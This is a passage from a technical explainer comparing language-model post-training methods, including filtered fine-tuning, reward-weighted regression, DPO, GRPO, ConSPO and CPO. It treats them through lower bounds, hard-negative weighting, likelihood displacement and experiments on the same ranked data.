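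Filtered fine-tuning on a large sample therefore moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning at the first training step. The two methods diverge later because the samples still come from the old policy. In the lever example, supervised training keeps fitting the two-to-one ratio of right to left pulls among the old policy's successes. If the new policy draws fresh samples, the ratio among its successes is four to one, and training on those raises the success rate from 0.83 to 0.90. A third round raises it to 0.94. The failures never enter the training set, but excluding them changes its ratio of right to left pulls.

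Qin and Springenberg's own remedy is similar. They weight each stored success by its probability under a recent version of the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This makes the old successes resemble what the new policy would produce, and it tightens the bound. It can also make a few weights enormous, so they clip or smooth the weights.

Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,000 curated solutions, solved 66.7 percent of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 56.7 percent, a difference of three problems out of 30. They could not compute the probabilities of the model that had written the solutions, so they used the starting model's instead, which departs from the theory.

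A tighter bound doesn't always produce a better model. Zhu and colleagues studied dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies the loss on each known answer by the probability that the model already gives it, and proved that this tightens the bound. With 10,000 training examples, it raised average accuracy on mathematics to 27.8 percent, compared with 16.7 for supervised fine-tuning. On medical questions it scored 29.2 percent, below the 31.4 the model scored before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the model drifting towards the shrinking share of examples to which it already gives high probability. When they added a KL penalty, the medical score rose to 42.0 and the mathematics score to 28.8.

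### Sampling again

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, work out what happens when a pipeline repeats the whole cycle of sampling, scoring and weighting. If each output counts in proportion to its score and the model fits its targets perfectly, then after k rounds its probability for an output is proportional to

ref(y) × score(y)^k

In the four-output example, A's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.18 after one round, 0.59 after five and 0.93 after ten. In the limit, the policy always produces the best output that the initial policy could produce. An output with an initial probability of zero stays at zero however good it is, and in practice so does one that the pipeline never samples.

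With exponential weights, k rounds of RWR have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. A pipeline that repeats RWR therefore weakens the drift penalty with each round, unless it separately penalises drift from the original model. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) gives RWR's optimal policy as one that puts all its probability on a highest-scoring output, because it describes where repeated rounds end up. The table above spreads the probability over four outputs because it shows the best fit to one fixed set of samples. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proves convergence for the repeated version.

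Under the formula, more rounds change nothing for a pass/fail metric, because a score of 1 stays 1 when multiplied by itself. A perfect fit after one round already puts all the probability on passing outputs, in their original proportions. Repeated rounds can still help real models, which don't fit perfectly and may solve problems in round two that they never solved in round one.

A pipeline can also draw new samples during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a method that does this after every S gradient steps. With S = 1, it is the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. With a larger S, it becomes a series of supervised problems, each of which moves the policy towards a fixed set of reward-weighted samples. In a simplified setting with a separate parameter for each output and exact average gradients, they prove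 that the method eventually leads to the best output for every S.

Constant resampling isn't always faster. From some starting points where the best of K outputs has a small probability x, REINFORCE stays near worse outputs for on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps. A suitable S reduces this to the order of (1/x) × log(1/x). For four outputs and x = 0.01, that is a drop from roughly a million steps to a few hundred, up to constant factors. REINFORCE gets stuck because it keeps sampling outputs that are already likely. Reusing old samples avoids this by keeping the best output's share of the training set fixed.

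The opposite constraint appears when a pipeline resamples rarely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples tends to keep the policy close to the distribution that produced its samples, which limits progress before the next round. The paper also explains that many pipelines still use only positive weights because negative weights can let the loss fall forever. If a pipeline subtracts the average score in the four-output example, D's weight becomes −0.4. Training then lowers D's probability directly, and the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. Mukherjee and colleagues use standardised scores of this kind to reduce noise in the gradient, but the lower bound then no longer holds. They prove only a limit on the error, which can be large if the policy moves far.

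### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO as one objective

The lower bound connects supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to connect supervised fine-tuning to DPO as well. They start from imitation learning, which trains the policy to match an expert's behaviour, and add a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They rewrite this objective as a search over reward functions, each with its own best policy. When they substitute DPO's implicit reward, the objective becomes the average log-probability of the expert's outputs, plus terms they treat as constants. That is the supervised loss, so they conclude that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward, "same as DPO".

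The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The training outputs come from an expert whose distribution the policy should match.
- Total variation, which depends on the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, measures the mismatch. Other measures lead to other losses.
- The policy can reach the exact optimum for any reward, as in the derivation of DPO.
- The initial reward is one for which the initial policy is already optimal.

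The derivation of the supervised loss replaces a function of the reward with the reward itself. For total variation, this replacement is valid only over a limited range of rewards, and an implicit reward is not restricted to that range.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the fact that supervised fine-tuning and DPO both search among policies with implicit rewards is weak evidence that they find similar policies. Any policy that gives some probability to everything the reference model can write is optimal for its own implicit reward. Even a model trained on random text would have one.

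The two methods use different data to choose among those policies. Wang, Cheng and colleagues say their framework "does not introduce negative samples", so it contains no rejected outputs. In their account, supervised fine-tuning moves the policy in the average direction of the demonstrations, while DPO moves it along the difference between chosen and rejected outputs. A theory that treats the methods as the same has to leave out the rejected output's term. Because of that term, the DPO loss can fall even when the chosen output becomes less probable.

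The two losses also use the reference model differently. In the supervised loss, its log-probability is a constant that does not affect the gradient, so nothing keeps the policy close to the reference model. In DPO, it affects how strongly each pair changes the policy. Wang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing constraint and recommend a smaller learning rate during supervised fine-tuning to compensate. In one case this raised the win rate after a later DPO stage from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. The advice may well be good, but a smaller learning rate could help for many reasons, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

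### Where supervised learning becomes reinforcement learning

Almost any training method can be described as reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the supervised gradient with the policy gradient, which reinforcement learning follows to raise the average reward. The two match if the known answer gets a reward of 1 divided by its current probability and every other answer gets 0. The known answer would then get 100 when its probability was 0.01, but only 2 when its probability was 0.5. No fixed metric changes its score for the same answer in this way, and the reward doesn't measure the answer's quality. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't mean that supervised fine-tuning optimises a reward that anyone intended.

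A more useful test is whether the training data depend on the policy being trained. Once a pipeline has sampled and scored its outputs, filtered fine-tuning and RWR are supervised learning in the full sense. They minimise a standard loss against fixed targets, and you could save the outputs and their weights to a file and train on them with ordinary supervised software. A single round of DPO on metric-ranked pairs also counts as supervised by this test, because its labels don't change during training.

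Training becomes reinforcement learning when the updated policy generates the next set of outputs, so that each update changes the data the model learns from. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) express this view in their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. On this view, supervised and reinforcement learning differ by degree, which S measures in the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues. The repeated DPO in the REBEL experiments is closer to reinforcement learning than the translation pipeline, which sampled only once.

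The aim can be the same however often the pipeline samples, since even one round of filtered fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the average score. Whether the pipeline uses pairs is a separate choice.

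## Rejected answers as hard negatives

Filtered fine-tuning discards low-scoring outputs, whereas a DPO-style loss uses the lower-scoring output in each pair as an example of what not to write. Researchers trained models against wrong answers long before DPO and called it contrastive learning. If training on metric-ranked pairs is a form of contrastive learning, it already had a name that doesn't refer to preferences.

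### Searching for negatives and weighting them

*Contrastive learning* trains a model to score the right match for an input above wrong matches, called negatives. A film recommender can treat a film the user watched as the right match and draw negatives from the films the user didn't watch. Most of these negatives are easy. If the user watches only crime dramas, the model probably already gives a cartoon for toddlers a low score, so lowering it further teaches the model little. A hard negative is a wrong item that the model currently scores highly. *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a negative's hardness as its predicted score.

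Papers use the term *hard-negative mining* for two different operations:

- Searching decides which negatives enter training. One method ranks all the unwatched films by score and draws from the top of the list. Another draws a film with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), so a low temperature τ favours the hardest ones.
- Weighting takes the negatives as given and pushes harder against those with higher scores.

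Searching for hard negatives can improve results as well as save time. Shi and colleagues compared both search methods with a baseline that used every negative at every step. If searching only saved time, the baseline should have found a better solution, but the search methods did better on all three datasets. The researchers' explanation is that training on the hardest negatives optimises the order at the top of the list, which is the only part users see. Negatives should therefore be harder when the list of recommendations is shorter.

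The sampling step in the translation pipeline is already a search of this kind. If an output's score is its log-probability and τ is 1, then exp(score / τ) is the output's probability, so drawing negatives in proportion to it means sampling from the model. But the selection step then works against this search, because it selects by metric score and ignores how often the model makes each mistake. In the four-output example, B is the hardest negative to A because the model produces it 40 percent of the time, followed by C at 30 percent and D at 20. The pipeline picks D, the easiest of the three.

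### DPO's gradient weight

DPO does no searching, but it does weight. Call the chosen output's implicit reward minus the rejected output's the gap, so that the loss for a pair is −log σ(gap). When the gap grows slightly, the loss falls at a rate of σ(−gap). The gap contains β times the log-probability of each output, so a gradient step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−gap) × [gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected)]

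The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they vanish from the square brackets and survive only inside the gap. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls the two terms in the brackets positive and negative learning. Both have the same weight, which depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap in implicit reward | Weight σ(−gap) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
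| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

A rejected output gets a weight above one half if its implicit reward is higher than the chosen output's, and a weight near zero if its implicit reward is much lower. This is hard-negative weighting, with the implicit reward as the score.

The weight also keeps training from pushing the rejected output down too far. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without it could make the model degenerate. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why. When training raises a token's probability p, the push on the token's raw score is 1 − p, which shrinks as p rises. When training lowers p, the push is still 1 − p, so it grows as p falls, almost doubling between p = 0.5 and p = 0.01. Pairing the outputs solves this because the weight shrinks once the rejected output is far enough behind the preferred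 one.

Mao and colleagues also built a loss that restrains the update to each token separately and needs only a good or bad label for each output, not pairs. It roughly matched the best pairwise methods on two question-answering benchmarks and did less damage to the models' reasoning. Pairs may therefore help at least partly by stabilizing training, rather than by showing which output is better.

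### Difficulty relative to the reference model

In a recommender, a hard negative is an item that the model is likely to recommend. The equivalent for a language model is a rejected output that the model is likely to write. DPO's weight instead depends on how much training has changed the relative probability of the two outputs. Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half, however likely the model is to write the rejected output.

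Later in training, the two kinds of difficulty can point in opposite directions. Take two pairs, with β at 0.5:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Rejected output 1,000 times as probable | Chosen output 1,000 times as probable |
| Now | Rejected output 2.5 times as probable | Unchanged |
| DPO's weight | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Weight from raw log-probabilities | 0.61 | 0.03 |

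DPO gives the first pair little weight, as if it were nearly learned, even though the model still ranks the wrong output higher. It gives ten times as much weight to a pair that the model ranked correctly before training. The last row shows what the same loss would do without a reference model.

This helps explain why Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, which were trained with DPO or RLHF and included Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, gave the preferred output the higher probability in fewer than 60 percent of cases on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four such models did so in only 40 to 42 percent of cases, or 53 to 54 percent after an adjustment for length. Papers often report a much higher number, the share of pairs in which the chosen output has the higher implicit reward. But a model generates text from its raw probabilities, without using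 the implicit reward.

The reference model is useful here because raw probability falls with length, which often makes a good long answer look harder to separate from a bad short one than it should. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes most of that effect, along with anything else that makes a text improbable for reasons unrelated to quality. Chen, Malladi and colleagues themselves don't recommend raw ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

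Another option is to keep DPO's loss and add a second weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes one such method, weighted preference optimization, which gives more influence to pairs more compatible with the current policy. This partly restores the notion of difficulty used in recommender systems.

### From recommenders to softmax DPO

The resemblance between DPO and recommender losses is close enough to state as an equation. *Bayesian personalized ranking* (BPR) is a standard loss for recommenders. For a user, a film that the user watched and a film that the user didn't, it is

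−log σ(score(watched) − score(unwatched))

Putting implicit rewards in place of the scores gives the DPO loss. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extend the comparison to several negatives. They describe a user's history to a language model in words, ask for the title of the next item, and compare the right title with several wrong ones drawn at random. The *softmax loss* for this setting is the negative logarithm of the right item's share:

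−log [exp(score(right)) / (exp(score(right)) + sum over wrong items of exp(score(wrong)))]

With implicit rewards as the scores, this becomes softmax DPO (S-DPO), which reduces to ordinary DPO when there is only one wrong item. The extra negatives matter because S-DPO divides its downward push among them in proportion to exp(implicit reward). Chen, Tan and colleagues call this an inherent benefit of mining hard negatives, but the negatives are random, so in the terms above it is weighting rather than mining.

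The equations match exactly, but the scores mean the same thing only under a condition that Chen, Tan and colleagues state. A recommender ranks items by the score in its loss, whereas a language model ranks them by probability, and implicit reward tracks probability only if the reference model assigns all the items about the same probability. They describe this as a reference model with no knowledge of recommendation, but theirs has such knowledge because it has already had supervised fine-tuning on recommendation data. For free text the condition cannot hold in general, because any useful reference model gives a translation a far higher probability than gibberish. It can hold roughly between two particular outputs, such as B and C.

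The next example shows how much the condition matters. A is the right answer, B, C and D are its negatives, and β is again 0.5. The table shows how S-DPO divides its downward push among the negatives.

| Negative | Metric score | Reference-model probability | Share at the first step | Share at the best policy | Share if the reference model were uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
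| C | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The "best policy" is the one that maximises the drift-penalised objective. The last column keeps the policy's probabilities at 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 but sets the reference model's probability to 0.25 for each output. S-DPO initially singles out B, the model's most common alternative to A, only in that case. With the real reference model, it initially treats all three alternatives alike.

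*LLaVE* (2025) describes a model that matches images with text, and borrows the idea of a reward model from preference learning to decide how heavily to penalize each wrong match. In one version the model is its own reward model, so the "reward" of a wrong match is the score the model already gives it. The method involves nobody's preferences and is ordinary hard-negative weighting described in the terms of preference learning.

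### Passing and failing outputs

Training with verifiable rewards also contrasts good outputs with bad ones, although its name doesn't mention the contrast. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm from the DeepSeekMath paper, samples a group of outputs for each question and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers each output's probability.

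Suppose passing outputs score 1, failing outputs score 0, and a share p of the outputs pass. The average score is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that each pass is pushed up by √((1 − p)/p) and each failure is pushed down by √(p/(1 − p)). Averaged over the group, the upward and downward pushes each contribute √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore raises the average score of the passing outputs relative to that of the failing ones, weighted by √(p(1 − p)).

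| Pass rate | Push up on each pass | Push down on each failure | Weight of the whole contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

At a pass rate of 0.1, the one passing output in a group of ten gets a push of 3, and the nine failures split an equal push in the opposite direction. If all the outputs pass or all fail, there is nothing to contrast, just as a tied batch gives no pair.

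Other researchers call these same labels preferences. Pang and colleagues checked final answers and called the training preference optimization, while GRPO users run the same check and call the result a reward. Mroueh distinguishes reinforcement learning from preference optimization partly by saying that preference optimization needs labeled training data. But one of the three kinds of verifiable reward Mroueh lists compares an output with a known answer, which is also a label.

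GRPO penalizes every failure in a group equally, however likely the model was to write it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) treats this as a flaw. It also points out that GRPO scores an output by how its token probabilities have changed since the last round of sampling, so the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers can grow while the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to a right one. DPO has the same problem because it scores outputs relative to a reference model.

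The proposed replacement, ConSPO, scores each output by its average log-probability per token and contrasts each passing output with all the failing ones through a softmax loss. The loss lowers a failing output's score with a strength proportional to exp(score / τ), and it raises a passing output's score more strongly when failing outputs score close to it or above it. A small margin, which grows during training, keeps the loss separating the scores after a passing output has moved slightly above the failing ones.

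The researchers trained several small models and averaged their accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Best other method | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |

Replacing the softmax contrast with GRPO's plain difference lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 44.4 to 42.7, the largest drop of any change the researchers tried. They conclude that adapting to the current score gaps is central to the method.

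The improvement looks real, but hard negatives probably explain little of it, because the researchers set the temperature τ to 10. Suppose the tokens of one failing output have a typical probability of 0.8 and those of another 0.5, a big difference. Their scores are −0.22 and −0.69, so the first output, the harder negative, is pushed down only exp(0.47/10) ≈ 1.05 times as hard as the second. At this temperature the softmax weights all failures nearly equally. The researchers report that much smaller temperatures, which would separate the failures, made training less stable.

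The softmax loss also changes how much each question counts. In a group of ten answers with nearly equal scores, a question with one pass has a total weight of about 0.90 under ConSPO, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. A question with five passes has a weight of about 0.83 under ConSPO and 0.5 under GRPO. ConSPO therefore shifts training towards questions that the model usually gets wrong, which could account for much of the gain.

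GRPO also puts some emphasis on hard negatives. It samples from the model, so the model's more frequent mistakes appear in more groups, and GRPO pushes them down more often. In the four-output example, if A and B pass and C and D fail, C accounts for 60 percent of the failures.

### Acceptable outputs among the negatives

The more a method concentrates on hard negatives, the more it matters that they are really wrong. In the S-DPO table, B gets the largest downward push, yet it has the second-best metric score and may be a good translation. Recommenders have a similar problem, because a user may love a film they haven't watched. High-scoring negatives are the most likely to be mislabeled, since a decent model scores good items highly.

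*On the Effectiveness of Sampled Softmax Loss for Item Recommendation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that some recommenders have partial protection. If the score is the cosine similarity between the user and item vectors, the push against a negative first grows with similarity, then falls sharply towards zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the fall begins at a similarity of about 0.95. Wu, Wang and colleagues consider this useful because negatives that score so high may be items the user would like.

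DPO's weight on a pair keeps rising towards 1 as the rejected output's implicit reward pulls ahead of the chosen output's. When a metric ranked the pair, the cause may well be an error in that ranking. Word overlap can favour a sentence with the wrong day, as in the postponed meeting example, and a strict string match can fail a solution that ends in 0.5 when the known answer is 1/2. If the model rightly assigns the rejected output a high probability, the gap at first moves against the label, and DPO gives the mislabelled pair more weight.

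### When the chosen output loses probability

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen output loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *likelihood displacement* and studies where the lost probability goes.

Their simplest experiment uses one prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single pair of answers. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in a one-billion-parameter model fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

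The reason is that a language model computes a word's raw score as the dot product of the word's vector and a vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and the subtraction removes what they share.

Suppose each word had two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how emphatic, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 2) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), so the negativity coordinate cancels. A step in that direction changes the raw scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and 0. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

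For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the vectors the model computes while reading each text. They sum the vectors for the chosen output and for the rejected one, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the dot product of the chosen sum with itself. When they trained on batches of 512 pairs with different similarity levels, higher similarity led to more severe displacement in every model. Training on pairs with low similarity made the chosen outputs more probable.

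Earlier work attributed displacement to pairs that share most of their words. In "The meeting was postponed until Friday" and "The meeting was postponed until Monday", the first five words are identical, so they cancel in the loss and DPO trains only the choice of day. If the preferred "Friday" falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and the rejected "Monday" from 0.30 to 0.03, the loss improves although the model now usually names some other day. But Razin and colleagues found that in two general chat datasets, displacement was predicted by how similar the two answers were inside the model and not by the number of differing words.

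Shared words may matter more in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution can differ by a single token. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the right token already has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the two started out equally likely and β is 0.1, DPO's weight is still 0.43, barely below the initial 0.5. The weight therefore does little to slow training, which keeps pushing the wrong token down long after the model has learned the difference. *GAW-PO* (2026) proposes giving each token of the rejected output its own weight between 0 and 1, so that training need not push against all of them equally.

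Displacement can make a model much less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two replies to each of a set of such requests. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, even though the training was meant only to teach it to refuse.

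In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both replies were refusals. These pairs combined both hazards, because the rejected reply was acceptable by the only standard that counted and was very similar to the chosen one. Breaking ties at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general chat ability, so displacement is likely harmless in many settings because the probability moves to other good answers.

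### Which pairs to train on

Razin and colleagues recommend training on clearly distinct pairs. When they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity, refusals no longer fell. Adding a supervised term on the chosen output, as SLiC does on the known answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. A pipeline with a pass/fail metric should therefore drop ties rather than break them with a second, weaker signal.

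Huang and Goyal seem to recommend the opposite, since they favour pairs with small differences in wording. They choose the pair with the highest value of

(σ(score gap) − 0.5) / (number of differing tokens + difference in reference-model log-probability + 1)

Suppose A and D differ by 20 tokens, and A and C by 5. The pair A over D scores 0.19 / 21.7 = 0.009, and A over C scores 0.10 / 7.1 = 0.014, so this rule would choose C as the negative, which the model writes more often than D. Across the training sets tested, the measure correlated at 0.59 with improvement on a chat benchmark, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone.

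The two recommendations agree about pairs of refusals, which do badly on both because they have almost no real difference in quality. They disagree about pairs in which a right and a wrong solution differ by one digit. Huang and Goyal's measure ranks these pairs very highly, while some researchers delete them to stop DPO from collapsing on mathematics. Mao and colleagues report that deleting them works but often hurts performance on question answering. The right choice probably depends on the task.

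Huang and Goyal also warn about pipelines in which the chosen and rejected outputs come from different sources. A small Llama 3.2 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2 percent on AlpacaEval. Training on pairs of its own outputs, ranked by a reward model, raised this to 22.8 percent. But when the chosen output always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, the rate fell to 10.3 percent. The stronger model's outputs differed in ways unrelated to quality, such as using more emojis, and in a companion experiment the trained model picked up these differences. Always using the known answer as the chosen output carries the same risk, because the easiest difference to learn may be between human and machine style.

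When people do the ranking, cost limits the choice of pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, assume that generating outputs is cheap and asking people about them is expensive. They therefore generate many outputs and, before anyone judges them, calculate which comparisons would most improve the final policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two outputs with similar hidden scores reveals more about those scores than comparing two with very different ones, so the best and worst outputs are often not the most useful pair to ask people about.

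A fixed metric can score all 32 translations before the pipeline chooses a pair, so querying it specifically on close calls has no benefit. Training time is still limited, and the pipeline could use it on a bad translation that the model often writes instead of the worst one that it happened to write once.

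## Experiments that compare the methods on the same ranked data

A paper may report that DPO on metric-ranked pairs beat supervised fine-tuning on the known answers. That doesn't show that contrasting good and bad outputs helped, because the two training runs usually differ in several ways at once:

- DPO trains on rejected outputs, and supervised fine-tuning ignores them.
- DPO measures every change against a reference model.
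- The model itself often wrote the outputs in the pairs, while a person or a stronger model wrote the known answers.
- Some pipelines sample new outputs from the updated model and train again.

To show what the contrast with rejected outputs adds, an experiment has to change only how those outputs are used. Few experiments fully do this.

### Training with and without the rejected output

Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B Chat in several ways on the pairs from their first round of sampling. The table gives accuracy in percent on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition problems (MATH).

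| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on the chosen outputs | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus a supervised term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three datasets. Likelihood displacement plausibly explains this, since the chosen GSM8K solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it when the loss included the supervised term.

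Adding the DPO term to the supervised loss improved accuracy by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH. Supervised training on correct solutions had also raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, and the DPO term prevented that. But the DPO term adds both a reference model and the rejected outputs, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

A translation experiment can. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, studied contrastive preference optimization (CPO), whose loss for a pair is

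−log σ(β log policy(chosen) − β log policy(rejected)) − log policy(chosen)

The loss has no reference model, and without its first term it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen output. Comparing CPO with supervised fine-tuning therefore isolates the rejected output. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model both ways, mostly on pairs ranked by xCOMET-QE, a learned scorer that needs no known answer. They then scored new translations with xCOMET-QE:

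| Source of the pairs | Into English: supervised | Into English: CPO | Out of English: supervised | Out of English: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of three translations, by the model, GPT-4 and a person | 89.13 | 89.95 | 92.38 | 92.75 |
| Two of the model's own samples | 88.51 | 89.35 | 92.17 | 92.69 |
| GPT-4's translation always chosen | 89.81 | 89.69 | 91.96 | 90.50 |
| The human translation always chosen | 88.04 | 81.95 | 92.35 | 86.97 |

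The untrained model scored 87.80 translating into English and 91.91 translating out of English. When the model wrote both outputs in each pair, supervised fine-tuning raised the into-English score by 0.7 points, and CPO, which contrasts the two outputs, raised it by about 1.5, roughly twice as much. The same scorer ranked the pairs and graded the results, which may inflate CPO's gain.

Training on the contrast between chosen and rejected outputs did harm when the chosen output always came from the same outside source. When human translations were always chosen, CPO left the model well below its starting point, even though the researchers kept only pairs in which the human translation scored higher. Supervised fine-tuning on the same human translations did not cause such a drop. This fits Huang and Goyal's warning that a model can learn to tell two sources apart instead of learning which output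 is better.

The same thing happened with chrF, a metric that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the known answer, here a human translation. If the human translation is one of the candidates, it always ranks first. Training with CPO on pairs ranked this way lowered the model's chrF score for translation into English from 58.53 to 45.32. When chrF ranked only the model's output and GPT-4's, CPO reached 60.63 and supervised fine-tuning 60.17. For translation out of English, the scores were 51.11 and 50.57. So on pairs that a fixed metric ranked against a known answer, training on the rejected output added about half a point.

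The quality of the rejected output also mattered. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built nine sets of pairs from the model's own samples and got the best results when the chosen translations were as good as possible and the rejected ones scored about 10 percent below the model's usual output. Much worse rejected translations helped less, which is a reason to doubt the common practice of pairing the best sample with the worst. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise argues that the quality of the chosen outputs limits what DPO can achieve, but that the quality of the rejected ones may not always be critical.

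### Recovering DPO's gain with supervised losses

If rejected outputs contain useful information, a supervised loss might also be able to use it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* with LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Their DPO baseline always uses the known answer as the chosen output and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

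Their alternative, nSFT, turns the model's mistakes into new questions with correct answers. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, one new question is whether it is a travel book, with the answer yes, and another is whether it is a recipe book, with the answer no. The model then trains on these and the known answers with the ordinary supervised loss.

The table's totals are sums of the changes on eight benchmarks, so +8 means an average gain of one point. They exclude a ninth benchmark, MME, which has a much larger scale.

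| Training images | Supervised, known answers | DPO, known answers chosen | nSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book covers | +1.1 | +2.3 | +14.4 |
| Photos with short captions | +1.0 | +7.9 | +16.2 |
| Photos with long descriptions | +3.7 | +4.8 | +18.7 |

DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by only about 0.15 points per benchmark on two of the three datasets, but it didn't damage the model the way CPO did with human translations. DPO's reference model, which CPO lacks, may have prevented this, but the tasks are also very different.

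The large gains from nSFT don't show that the rejected outputs contain that much information. For the two photo datasets, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with the known one and wrote five new exchanges per image, so the model also learned from GPT-4. Most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4 worked without its checklist of visual errors. The book covers are a better test because their questions came from a simple comparison with the known answer, without GPT-4. Even there, nSFT trained on more text than DPO did.

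Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain DPO's success by showing that its gradient is a weighted difference between two supervised gradients, one for each output. The gradient does have this form, but they give the wrong weight, 1 divided by the gap between the two log ratios. That gap is zero at the first step, so their weight would be infinite, while DPO's actual weight is one half.

One result suggests that DPO's explicit push against bad outputs improves the worst answers more than nSFT does. GPT-4 graded the accuracy of answers about 500 held-out images with short captions on a scale from 0 to 10. The ten worst answers averaged 0.40 before training, 0.70 after nSFT and 1.13 after DPO, while the ten best scored slightly higher after nSFT than after DPO. Ten answers are a small sample, but it makes sense that DPO would mostly remove the worst answers.

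The same researchers also tested the effect of the reference model separately, by adding a per-token penalty to supervised fine-tuning for drifting from that model. They compared the result with SeVa, a form of DPO that uses noisy model outputs as the rejected responses. On three benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning alone had scored 1.4, 1.5 and 0.7 points below SeVa, and the penalty recovered 0.6, 1.2 and 0.4 of those points. Part of the apparent benefit of rejected outputs may therefore come from staying close to the starting model.

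### Removing one half of the loss at different stages

The experiments so far either use or ignore rejected outputs throughout training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examines whether it matters when in training they are used. The researchers trained models on chat replies rated by AI and treated the finished model's answers to new prompts as the endpoint of training. At each stage, they measured whether the positive half of the DPO gradient (which raises the probability of the chosen output) and the negative half (which lowers the probability of the rejected one) moved the model towards or away from those answers.

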